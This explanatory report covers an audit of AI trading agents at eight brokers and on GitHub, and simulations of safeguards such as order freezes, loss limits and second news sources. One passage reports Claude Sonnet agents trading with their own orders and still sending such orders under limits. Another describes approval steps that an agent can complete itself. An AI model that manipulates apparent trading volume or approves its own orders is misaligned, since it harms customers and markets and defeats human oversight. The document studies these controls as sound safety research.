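Robinhood does not offer uncovered options to agents, but its documents are inconsistent about which options trades it does allow. One support article describes agents as only buying options, while the instructions for the order tool also cover spreads and some sales. Under those instructions, an agent can sell a put if the account holds enough cash to pay for the shares, or a call if the account already holds them. Wang and Saxena based their score on the order tool, but if Robinhood allows only purchases, its agents can lose only the premium.

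A customer can still lose money by selling a put against cash. If she had $10,000 in her agent's account, she could lose $9,900 on the put in the example, but she would not owe the broker anything because the money is already in the account.

The table gives the audit's findings for the eight brokers. OKX is a crypto exchange, and the others deal mainly in conventional securities.

| Broker | Must a person approve every order? | Worst loss on options |
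|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | No, the customer can tell the agent not to ask | Limited by the cash or shares in the account |
| Alpaca | No | Limited by the cash or shares in the account |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes | No limit |
| TradeStation | Yes | No limit |
| tastytrade | No, the agent can confirm its own order | No limit |
| Public | No | No limit |
| Webull | No | No limit |
| OKX | No | No limit |

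The phrase "no limit" applies to an agent only if the customer's account has permission to sell uncovered options.

Webull's code includes limits on the size and value of orders, but its checks on options orders don't use them. Knight Capital similarly had a position limit in 2012 that its order checks didn't use. Public's software checks the format of an agent's options order, then accepts the order even if it opens an uncovered position.

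At tastytrade, an agent must first submit a trial version of the order. It receives a code, which it must send back within 60 seconds to place the real order. This can catch an order that changes between the two messages, but the same agent sends both, so the procedure has no independent checker.

Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, which is stricter than Robinhood's rule, but neither narrows what the agent may propose. TradeStation states that connecting an agent leaves the account's permissions unchanged, so an experienced options trader's agent can propose any type of trade she is allowed to make. Alpaca's ban on uncovered options probably protects a hurried customer better than an approval screen does, because the ban applies even if she doesn't read the order.

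Finder also says that Webull's agents can trade futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's cannot yet do. It says Public keeps its AI inside its own app, but Wang and Saxena examined a Public server that connects outside assistants, so Public may offer both.

SoFi offers a product called Composer, which carries out strategies the customer has reviewed in advance. Finder describes it as following predefined rules, which makes it closer to a trading algorithm than to an AI agent. The customer gives up flexibility but knows beforehand what the program will do when a price reaches a certain level.

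### The audit of 26 systems

Wang and Saxena also looked for agents outside the brokers, because anyone can write an options agent and connect it to an account. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 215 projects that met their criteria, 198 of them from 2026. Much of the growth came from one competition. Alpaca held a hackathon in late August and early September that required every entry to trade options, and 129 projects appeared in the two weeks around it.

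Most of these projects have few users, if any. Of the 215, 161 had no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The researchers therefore scored only 26 systems in detail: all eight brokers' products, the two academic designs they found, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen to cover a wider range of designs.

| | All 26 | 8 brokers | 7 popular projects | 9 less popular projects |
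|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Can act with no mandatory human step | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Require a person to approve every order | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Can sell uncovered options | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The academic designs have no column of their own because neither can place orders.

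Of the 17 systems that can act alone, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one, but the agent can complete it itself, it is off by default, or the customer can remove it. Two other systems can place orders but appear in neither approval row, because their language model can only reject trades that ordinary code has selected. This is a cautious use of a model, since its mistakes can make the customer miss an opportunity but cannot create an order.

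At four of the eight brokers (OKX, Public, Webull and tastytrade), an agent can incur an unlimited loss without anyone approving the order. The researchers found no pre-trade limit outside the model at OKX, Public and Webull. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation also allow unlimited losses but require approval. Robinhood and Alpaca let an agent act alone but restrict it to trades with limited losses.

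Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit, but six of those ten are less popular projects that the researchers picked for their design. Among the brokers and the popular projects, which have nearly all the users, only four of 15 enforce one. No broker enforces more than three safeguards outside the model. The two systems with the most safeguards enforce eight each, and they had zero and three stars.

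Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unlimited loss limit the size of an order, but this doesn't cap the loss if a single contract can lose any amount. Only four of the 22 systems calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a maximum before placing the trade. Five have monitoring with a kill switch outside the model.

None of the 26 compares its market data with an independent source. In 2022, a placeholder of −1 for a missing price misled a trader at Citigroup. An agent that trades options is exposed to more data errors because it also relies on estimates of how much a share price is likely to move, which neither the agent nor its owner can easily check by eye.

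### What the documents leave out

The researchers based the scores on published code, product pages and other documents, and did not place test orders. If a broker rejects dangerous orders on its own servers but does not disclose this, the audit counts the safeguard as missing. The audit can also overstate protection, because it counts a documented safeguard even if a customer has switched it off.

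For that reason, the finding that Public accepts uncovered sales is more reliable as a description of its agent software than as a prediction of what happens to each order. The scores for Robinhood have the same weakness because its documents contradict each other. Brokers could settle these questions by publishing the exact checks they apply to agents' orders, or by letting researchers test those checks on practice accounts.

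The scoring also involved judgement. One person scored the initial systems, and language models helped to score the 13 added later. No second person scored the same systems independently, so nobody knows how often another reviewer would have disagreed. The clearest findings, such as whether a product has an approval step, should depend less on judgement than findings about whether a safeguard is full or partial. Brokers also revise their documents often, so some scores may already be out of date.

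Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money, but this is weak evidence of safety. The products are only months old, the accounts are small on average, and a customer who has agreed to bear every loss has little reason to announce one. A loss might also look like an ordinary bad trade to others, because only the customer knows what she asked the agent to do.

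### Who should carry the risk

Robinhood says that customers choose the agent, instruct it and are responsible for the results. This position has some merit, because a broker does not compensate a customer who follows a bad tip from a newsletter, and it cannot test every model that its customers might connect. Robinhood also argues that agents previously needed "workarounds or unofficial APIs". A customer who gives a home-made program her password exposes her whole account, whereas a supported connection at least keeps the agent's trading separate from the rest of her savings.

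On 23 June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). Finder names Bill Foster and Brad Sherman as the group's leaders. The lawmakers asked what oversight and investor protections exist, what brokers and AI developers are responsible for, and whether Congress needs to change the law. They cited brokers' statements that the firms may not supervise or audit the agents. They requested a written answer by 31 July. In November, Finder still described the regulatory framework as unfinished.

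The claim that the customer chose the tool is weaker now than it was in May. A customer who uses an outside agent picks an AI company, and the broker receives only the orders, whereas a customer who uses Robinhood Agents picks a model in Robinhood's own app and uses controls that Robinhood designed. According to Finder, Robinhood still says that it does not control, supervise or audit these agents.

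The claim is also weaker for options than for shares. FINRA requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, after considering her experience and finances. An agent she connects to her account inherits that approval. If she earned permission to sell uncovered calls over twenty years, the agent can use it on its first order. In 2021 FINRA found that Robinhood had relied on "option account approval bots" with little human supervision, so the customer's own approval may not have been careful.

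Wang and Saxena propose that brokers give each agent its own options level, separate from its owner's, that excludes uncovered sales. This would remove the unlimited losses at six of the eight brokers without anyone having to rewrite an agent. An expert who wants her agent to sell uncovered calls would lose that ability, or would need a separate approval that the agent could not grant itself. That restriction seems minor, because she could still place those trades by hand. The proposal would also leave the customer responsible for choices that the broker is in no position to judge, such as which company to buy.

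A separate level for each agent would not address another of the lawmakers' concerns, that many agents built on similar models might make the same trade at once. The audit provides limited evidence of how similar the agents are. Of the 215 GitHub projects, 102 mention Claude or its maker, Anthropic, and 63 mention OpenAI or its GPT models, but a mention does not prove that a project uses the model, and 58 projects mention more than one supplier. If a fault in one widely used model caused agents to put a tenth of the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts into the same small company, there would be $25 million of unexpected buying in its shares, even if no customer's agent spent more than she had deposited.

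## Simulated tests of order limits and halts on AI trading agents

Researchers have begun to test safeguards for trading agents in simulated markets. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) placed one AI agent at a time under order limits and measured how much legitimate trading the limits blocked. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena let hundreds of agents trade the same stock and switched on one safeguard after another. Both papers are preprints.

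### One agent under order limits

TradeGauntlet simulates an exchange with a single security. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions on it. Of these, 1,440 used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the orders waiting in the market, its own open orders and trades, and the reason any of its orders had been rejected. It replied with its next orders.

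In half of the sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at a low price. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and trying to earn the difference between its two prices.

In some sessions, pre-trade limits rejected an order if it was more than twice the quantity normally available at the best prices, if it would have left the agent with waiting orders at more than two prices on one side, or if it would have traded with one of the agent's own orders. A stricter version also capped the combined size of the agent's waiting orders on each side. In half of the sessions, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the model's instructions, so they could compare an instruction with a control outside the model.

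They judged controls by three measures:

- **Detection** is the share of sessions in which surveillance rules, which inspect orders after they reach the market, raise an alert.
- **Prevention** compares a trader's wealth in two versions of the same session, one where its waiting orders move prices and one where they do not. The difference is what the trader gains by moving prices, and an effective limit shrinks it.
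- **Cost** is the legitimate trading that a control blocks or wrongly flags.

The prevention measure needs care because honest traders can also gain when their orders move prices, as one scripted market maker did in these tests. Such a gain is therefore not evidence of manipulation.

Neither model triggered an alert while buying. When they made markets, every alert was for an agent trading with itself. Suppose an agent has a waiting order to sell at $20.02. The price rises, and at its next decision the agent offers to buy at $20.03 without cancelling the old order. The exchange matches the two orders, so the agent buys from itself. Its holdings stay the same, but the trade makes the security look more actively traded than it is.

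The table gives Sonnet's results as a market maker. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold, in lots.

| Condition | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, no reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| No limits, reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Limits, no reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Limits, reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The reminder helped Sonnet and had no statistically clear effect on its fills across all its sessions. Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions without limits. The reminder reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit, so a reminder that improves one model's conduct may not improve another's.

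The limits removed the alerts because they reject any order that would trade with one of the agent's own orders. Sonnet still sent 16 such orders, so zero alerts do not prove that an agent complies with the rules.

### What the limits cost

The limits reduced Sonnet 3.2's two-sided fills by about 15% on average. Most of that reduction probably had nothing to do with self-trading. Of the 89 orders that the limits rejected, 63 would have added a third price level, and only 9 would have breached the cap on the total. A broker that blocked only self-trades would have rejected 16 of the same orders.

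Nandi and colleagues also tested the limits on ordinary trading algorithms. When the cap on waiting orders was twice the quantity normally available at the best prices, the fill rates of two algorithms that gradually bought shares fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the cap was half as high, their fill rates fell by 20 and 8 points, and two large market makers could hardly trade at all.

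Measuring the harm by lost volume can also overstate it. One patient market maker traded 31% less under the looser cap, but its profit did not change detectably. Another lost 9% of its volume when the simulator also blocked traders who cancelled more than 90% of their recent orders. The cap alone did not reduce its volume.

These results come from one company's models, one wording of the reminder and sessions of only 12 minutes. The researchers wrote the market scenarios, the limits and the alerts themselves. They dropped the 7% to 8% of sessions in which a model sent a reply the simulator could not read, which may have biased the comparisons. Only one AI agent traded at a time, so the sessions could not show what happens when many agents make the same decision.

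### What published trading agents lack

Wang and Saxena first rated the designs of 15 academic trading agents for robustness and security, using a scheme they call FARSIGHT. Robustness means foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, containing losses and recovering afterwards. Security covers false news, tampering with the agent, and harm that a compromised agent does to others.

None of the 15 designs described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to reply. No design both recorded where its news came from and required a second source before acting on it. Twelve received no credit on at least one of the four robustness measures.

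Written descriptions did not always match the software. The paper on QuantAgent, for example, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss order, but the published code contains neither. An agent may also have controls that its paper does not mention, so a low rating means only that the paper gives no evidence of them. Small differences between ratings are also unreliable, because a language model that rated the same designs disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the judgements.

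The designs also have a lot in common. All 15 use past prices, 14 use news, and 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A false headline could reach nearly all of them at once, and many might interpret it the same way.

### Three models read a headline

Wang and Saxena tested how OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini) react to 108 descriptions of a market, giving each model every description three times. In each description, the model managed 300 shares of a stock that had risen or fallen by up to 6% in five minutes. The shares were either newly bought or 3% below their purchase price. Half the descriptions included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

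DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. They nearly always sold the whole holding.

The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the shares it held were already below their purchase price. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

The results changed little with a more elaborate prompt, in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution, and with headlines about a profit warning and a chief executive's resignation. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination, and Luna in at least 20.

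The tests also included four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold every time they saw it. But when shown a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and usually replied that the report needed confirmation.

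Gemini seemed to recognise the Associated Press hoax from its training. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold in 96%. A test that uses famous hoaxes may therefore make a model look more sceptical than it would be about a new one.

### Four hundred agents in one stock

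Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, on its own staggered schedule. Agents act with probabilities taken from a language model's earlier answers, without calling the model again. If the model sold in 89% of its answers for a market state, an agent in that state sells with a probability of 89%.

"Value traders" in the simulation buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Together they buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the stock is too cheap. The price stops falling when they buy as fast as others sell, which gives a rough formula:

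**fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80**

The researchers subjected this market to three shocks. One was the fake headline. Another was an ordinary large sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula predicts a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. The last was an outside crash, about the size of the one in May 2010, in which someone sells 220,000 shares in five minutes.

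The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's measured decisions.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
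| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents own 120,000 shares between them, the same number as in the large sale. After the headline, they push the price down almost four times as far as that sale does, because nearly all of them sell within four minutes, while the large sale takes ten. Each agent also sells all its shares in a single order, which makes the selling uneven. The fall costs the agents' owners 5.2% of their holdings on average, although nothing has happened to the company.

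The crash becomes much more likely as the number of DeepSeek agents rises from 100 to 200. The headline causes a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300.

In the outside crash, the agents have only the price to react to. DeepSeek's agents sell as their losses grow, which lowers the price further and increases everyone else's losses. Gemini's agents deepen the fall to only 10.8%, because some of them buy. Luna's agents have no effect because that model did not trade on price changes without news.

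### An order freeze without a model call

The order freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after the price falls by three standard deviations of its normal movement over 60 seconds. Random noise moves the simulated price by about 1 cent a second, which typically adds up to no more than 8 cents in a minute, so a fall of about 23 cents starts the freeze.

Ordinary code checks the price, so the freeze begins without waiting for any agent's decision. After the headline, the first few sales trigger the freeze, which stops most of the other agents from selling. This cuts the average price fall from 9.6% to 1.1%. In the other two shocks, the freeze completely removes the agents' effect, so the price falls only as much as the outside sale alone would lower it.

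This rule can also stop agents when nothing is wrong. One 300-share sale moves the price by about 12 cents, so two close together can start the freeze. In a calm hour, the freeze stops 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Gemini's agents trade more because they buy after small falls, and they lose up to 24 minutes of trading in the hour.

A higher threshold of five standard deviations reduces these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. It protects slightly less, but combined with the loss limits, it still keeps the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

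### Halting an agent or selling its shares

The hard loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. Code calculates the loss from the broker's prices, so false text cannot affect it. A separate 300-share cap prevents further purchases but not sales.

Loss limits work well when falling prices make the agents sell. In the outside crash, the agents reach their limits and stop before they can deepen the fall. The limits work less well against the headline because agents sell on the news before they have lost anything, and six per cent of those runs still end in a crash.

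A stop-loss at the same 3% threshold has the opposite effect. It sells the agent's shares instead of halting the agent, which made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

If all 400 agents bought at $100 and have stop-loss orders at $97, they put 120,000 shares on sale almost at once when the price reaches $97. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004, so the price falls by at least $48 before the value traders can respond. If the agents have different purchase prices, the first sales trigger the next ones and the collapse takes a little longer. The stop-loss sales also bypassed the order freeze, so the outside crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs even with the freeze on. CME's five-second pause in 2010 guarded against the same kind of chain reaction.

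Halting an agent can leave its owner holding a falling stock. Wang and Saxena tested this risk by making the stock's true value fall by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the stock's new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

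This answers the objection when the market overreacts in a single fall, but not when a company keeps getting worse, because an owner who cannot sell on the first day may lose more on the second. One customer's interests also conflict with those of the rest. If nobody else has a stop-loss, hers may get her out at a reasonable price. The same order becomes dangerous when hundreds of agents have it, and she cannot tell from her own account how many do.

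### A second news source

Requiring a second source prevents the headline crash, because no agent acts on a report that only one source carries. It has no effect on the other two shocks, because the agents in them react to prices, not news.

The source check also has to work for nearly every agent. If it fails for a random 200 of 800 agents, they still act on the headline, and the market crashes in 80% to 100% of runs. The check can fail if one news site copies another and the agents count the copy as confirmation. Checking whether the source looks trustworthy would not help much, since the real hoaxes came through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake accounts marked as verified. When the freeze and loss limits are also switched on, the market does not crash in any run, even if the source check fails for half of the agents.

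### Why the moving band missed the fall

Wang and Saxena tested the headline in 300 runs, with 200 or 400 agents and all three models, and it never triggered a pause under Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The four real hoaxes did not trigger a pause in any of 1,500 runs either.

The agents sell over four minutes, so the five-minute average used to set the price bands falls along with the price, as it does in any steady decline. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over those four minutes. With one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has not quite reached it. Even if it did, it would have to stay there for 15 seconds for trading to halt, and by then the agents have run out of shares and the value traders are pushing the price up.

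LULD did better in the outside crash, where it paused trading twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The fall was still larger than the 9.2% seen without agents.

The simulated rule is simpler than the real one, which updates its reference price at most once every 30 seconds. A real band would lag further behind a falling price, so it might trigger a pause in some of these runs. But the simulation resembles a thinly traded stock, and most smaller companies' stocks have bands of 10%, which would make a pause less likely.

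### Why faster agents made the crash worse

In the simulation, agents that could react sooner made the outside crash worse. A group of 400 DeepSeek agents that decided every 60 seconds deepened it to 35.9%, about twice as far as agents that decided every 240 seconds.

The outside seller sells 733 shares a second. The 400 agents add 500 shares a second if they sell their 120,000 shares over 240 seconds, or 2,000 a second if they sell them over 60 seconds.

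| Time between decisions | Fall by the formula | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The formula slightly underestimates each fall, probably because it leaves out the lumpiness of the orders and the drop in the simulated market's liquidity when prices move quickly. But it captures most of the effect, which arises because a faster model sells the same shares in less time while the value traders buy no faster than before.

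With the freeze and loss limits, the 60-second agents added nothing to the 9.2% fall. The speed of the code that stops orders mattered, but the model's speed did not help.

### A simulation in which agents steadied prices

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a more favourable result under normal conditions. They also simulated a market in one asset, in which agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value.

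The two simulations gave their agents different information. Ross and colleagues showed each agent an estimate of the asset's value, so the agents could buy when the price was below that estimate. Wang and Saxena's agents had only prices and news, and the value traders corrected mispricing. Ross and colleagues also replaced random traders with agents, whereas Wang and Saxena added agents to a market that already had well-informed buyers. Agents with a sound estimate of value can steady a market, but a retail agent often has no such estimate.

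The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same misleading commentary. Eight comments in each round claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, worse than chance. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of this may have happened because the agents were following an instruction, not because they judged poorly.

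### Why different models do not cancel out each other's mistakes

If agents made unrelated mistakes, some would buy too much while others sold too much, and a large group would do little harm. Ross and colleagues express this with a formula for the average of N models' errors:

**variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²**

σ² is the variance of one model's errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models. Adding models shrinks the first part towards zero but leaves the second part unchanged. "Error" is a simplification, since the researchers measured the part of each trade that a model's response to mispricing did not explain.

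Seven models were given 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain no matter how many models were added. By this measure, a large group of such models is only about as good as two independent ones.

More capable models were also more alike, and models from the same company were not clearly more alike than models from different companies. A broker might therefore gain less than it hopes by spreading its customers over models from several companies. The evidence for this is limited because the 21 pairs of models are not independent observations. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs.

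A mixture of models protects a market only if the models respond differently to the particular shock. In Wang and Saxena's market, the headline also caused crashes when Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini had equal shares of the agents, in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400. Mixing helped more in the outside crash, which deepened to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because a third of the agents followed Luna and did not sell on price alone.

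### How far the crash results apply

The simulated market contains a single stock, whose value is constant in most of the tests. Its value traders buy at every price below $100, whereas many real buyers withdrew in May 2010. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand, the outside crash reached 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 agents. Simplified markets are common in this field. According to Xia and colleagues, only 47 of 80 studies that tested agents' trades reported explicit transaction costs.

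The agents' decisions rest on only nine answers for each market state, so the researchers drew new samples from those answers to see how much the results varied. The outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples, which makes that result fairly firm. With 800 Gemini agents facing the large sale, anywhere from none to all of the runs crashed, depending on the sample. Gemini rarely sold on price alone, so a few different answers could change the outcome. In a small live check, Luna itself decided for each agent after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as before.

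Another weakness is that the agents all hold the same number of shares, follow the same instructions and take equally long to decide, whereas real agents would differ. When each agent had its own decision time of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Giving the agents five different investing styles reduced crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents from about 90% of runs to 4%, but 400 still caused a crash every time. The variety also created a new problem, because "momentum trader" agents sold whenever prices fell, even if they followed Luna.

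It takes more agents to crash a more heavily traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent manages $30,000, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held roughly $1,250 in October. The 1,500 simulated agents would own $45 million of one stock, equal to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. At today's account sizes, such a crash therefore looks unlikely in a large company's shares and more plausible in a small company's.

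Every agent in the simulation also had the same controls, an advantage that the controls would lack in practice. If only half of the brokers introduced an order freeze, the other brokers' agents could keep selling, and 200 unprotected agents were enough to crash the simulated stock in 92% of headline runs.
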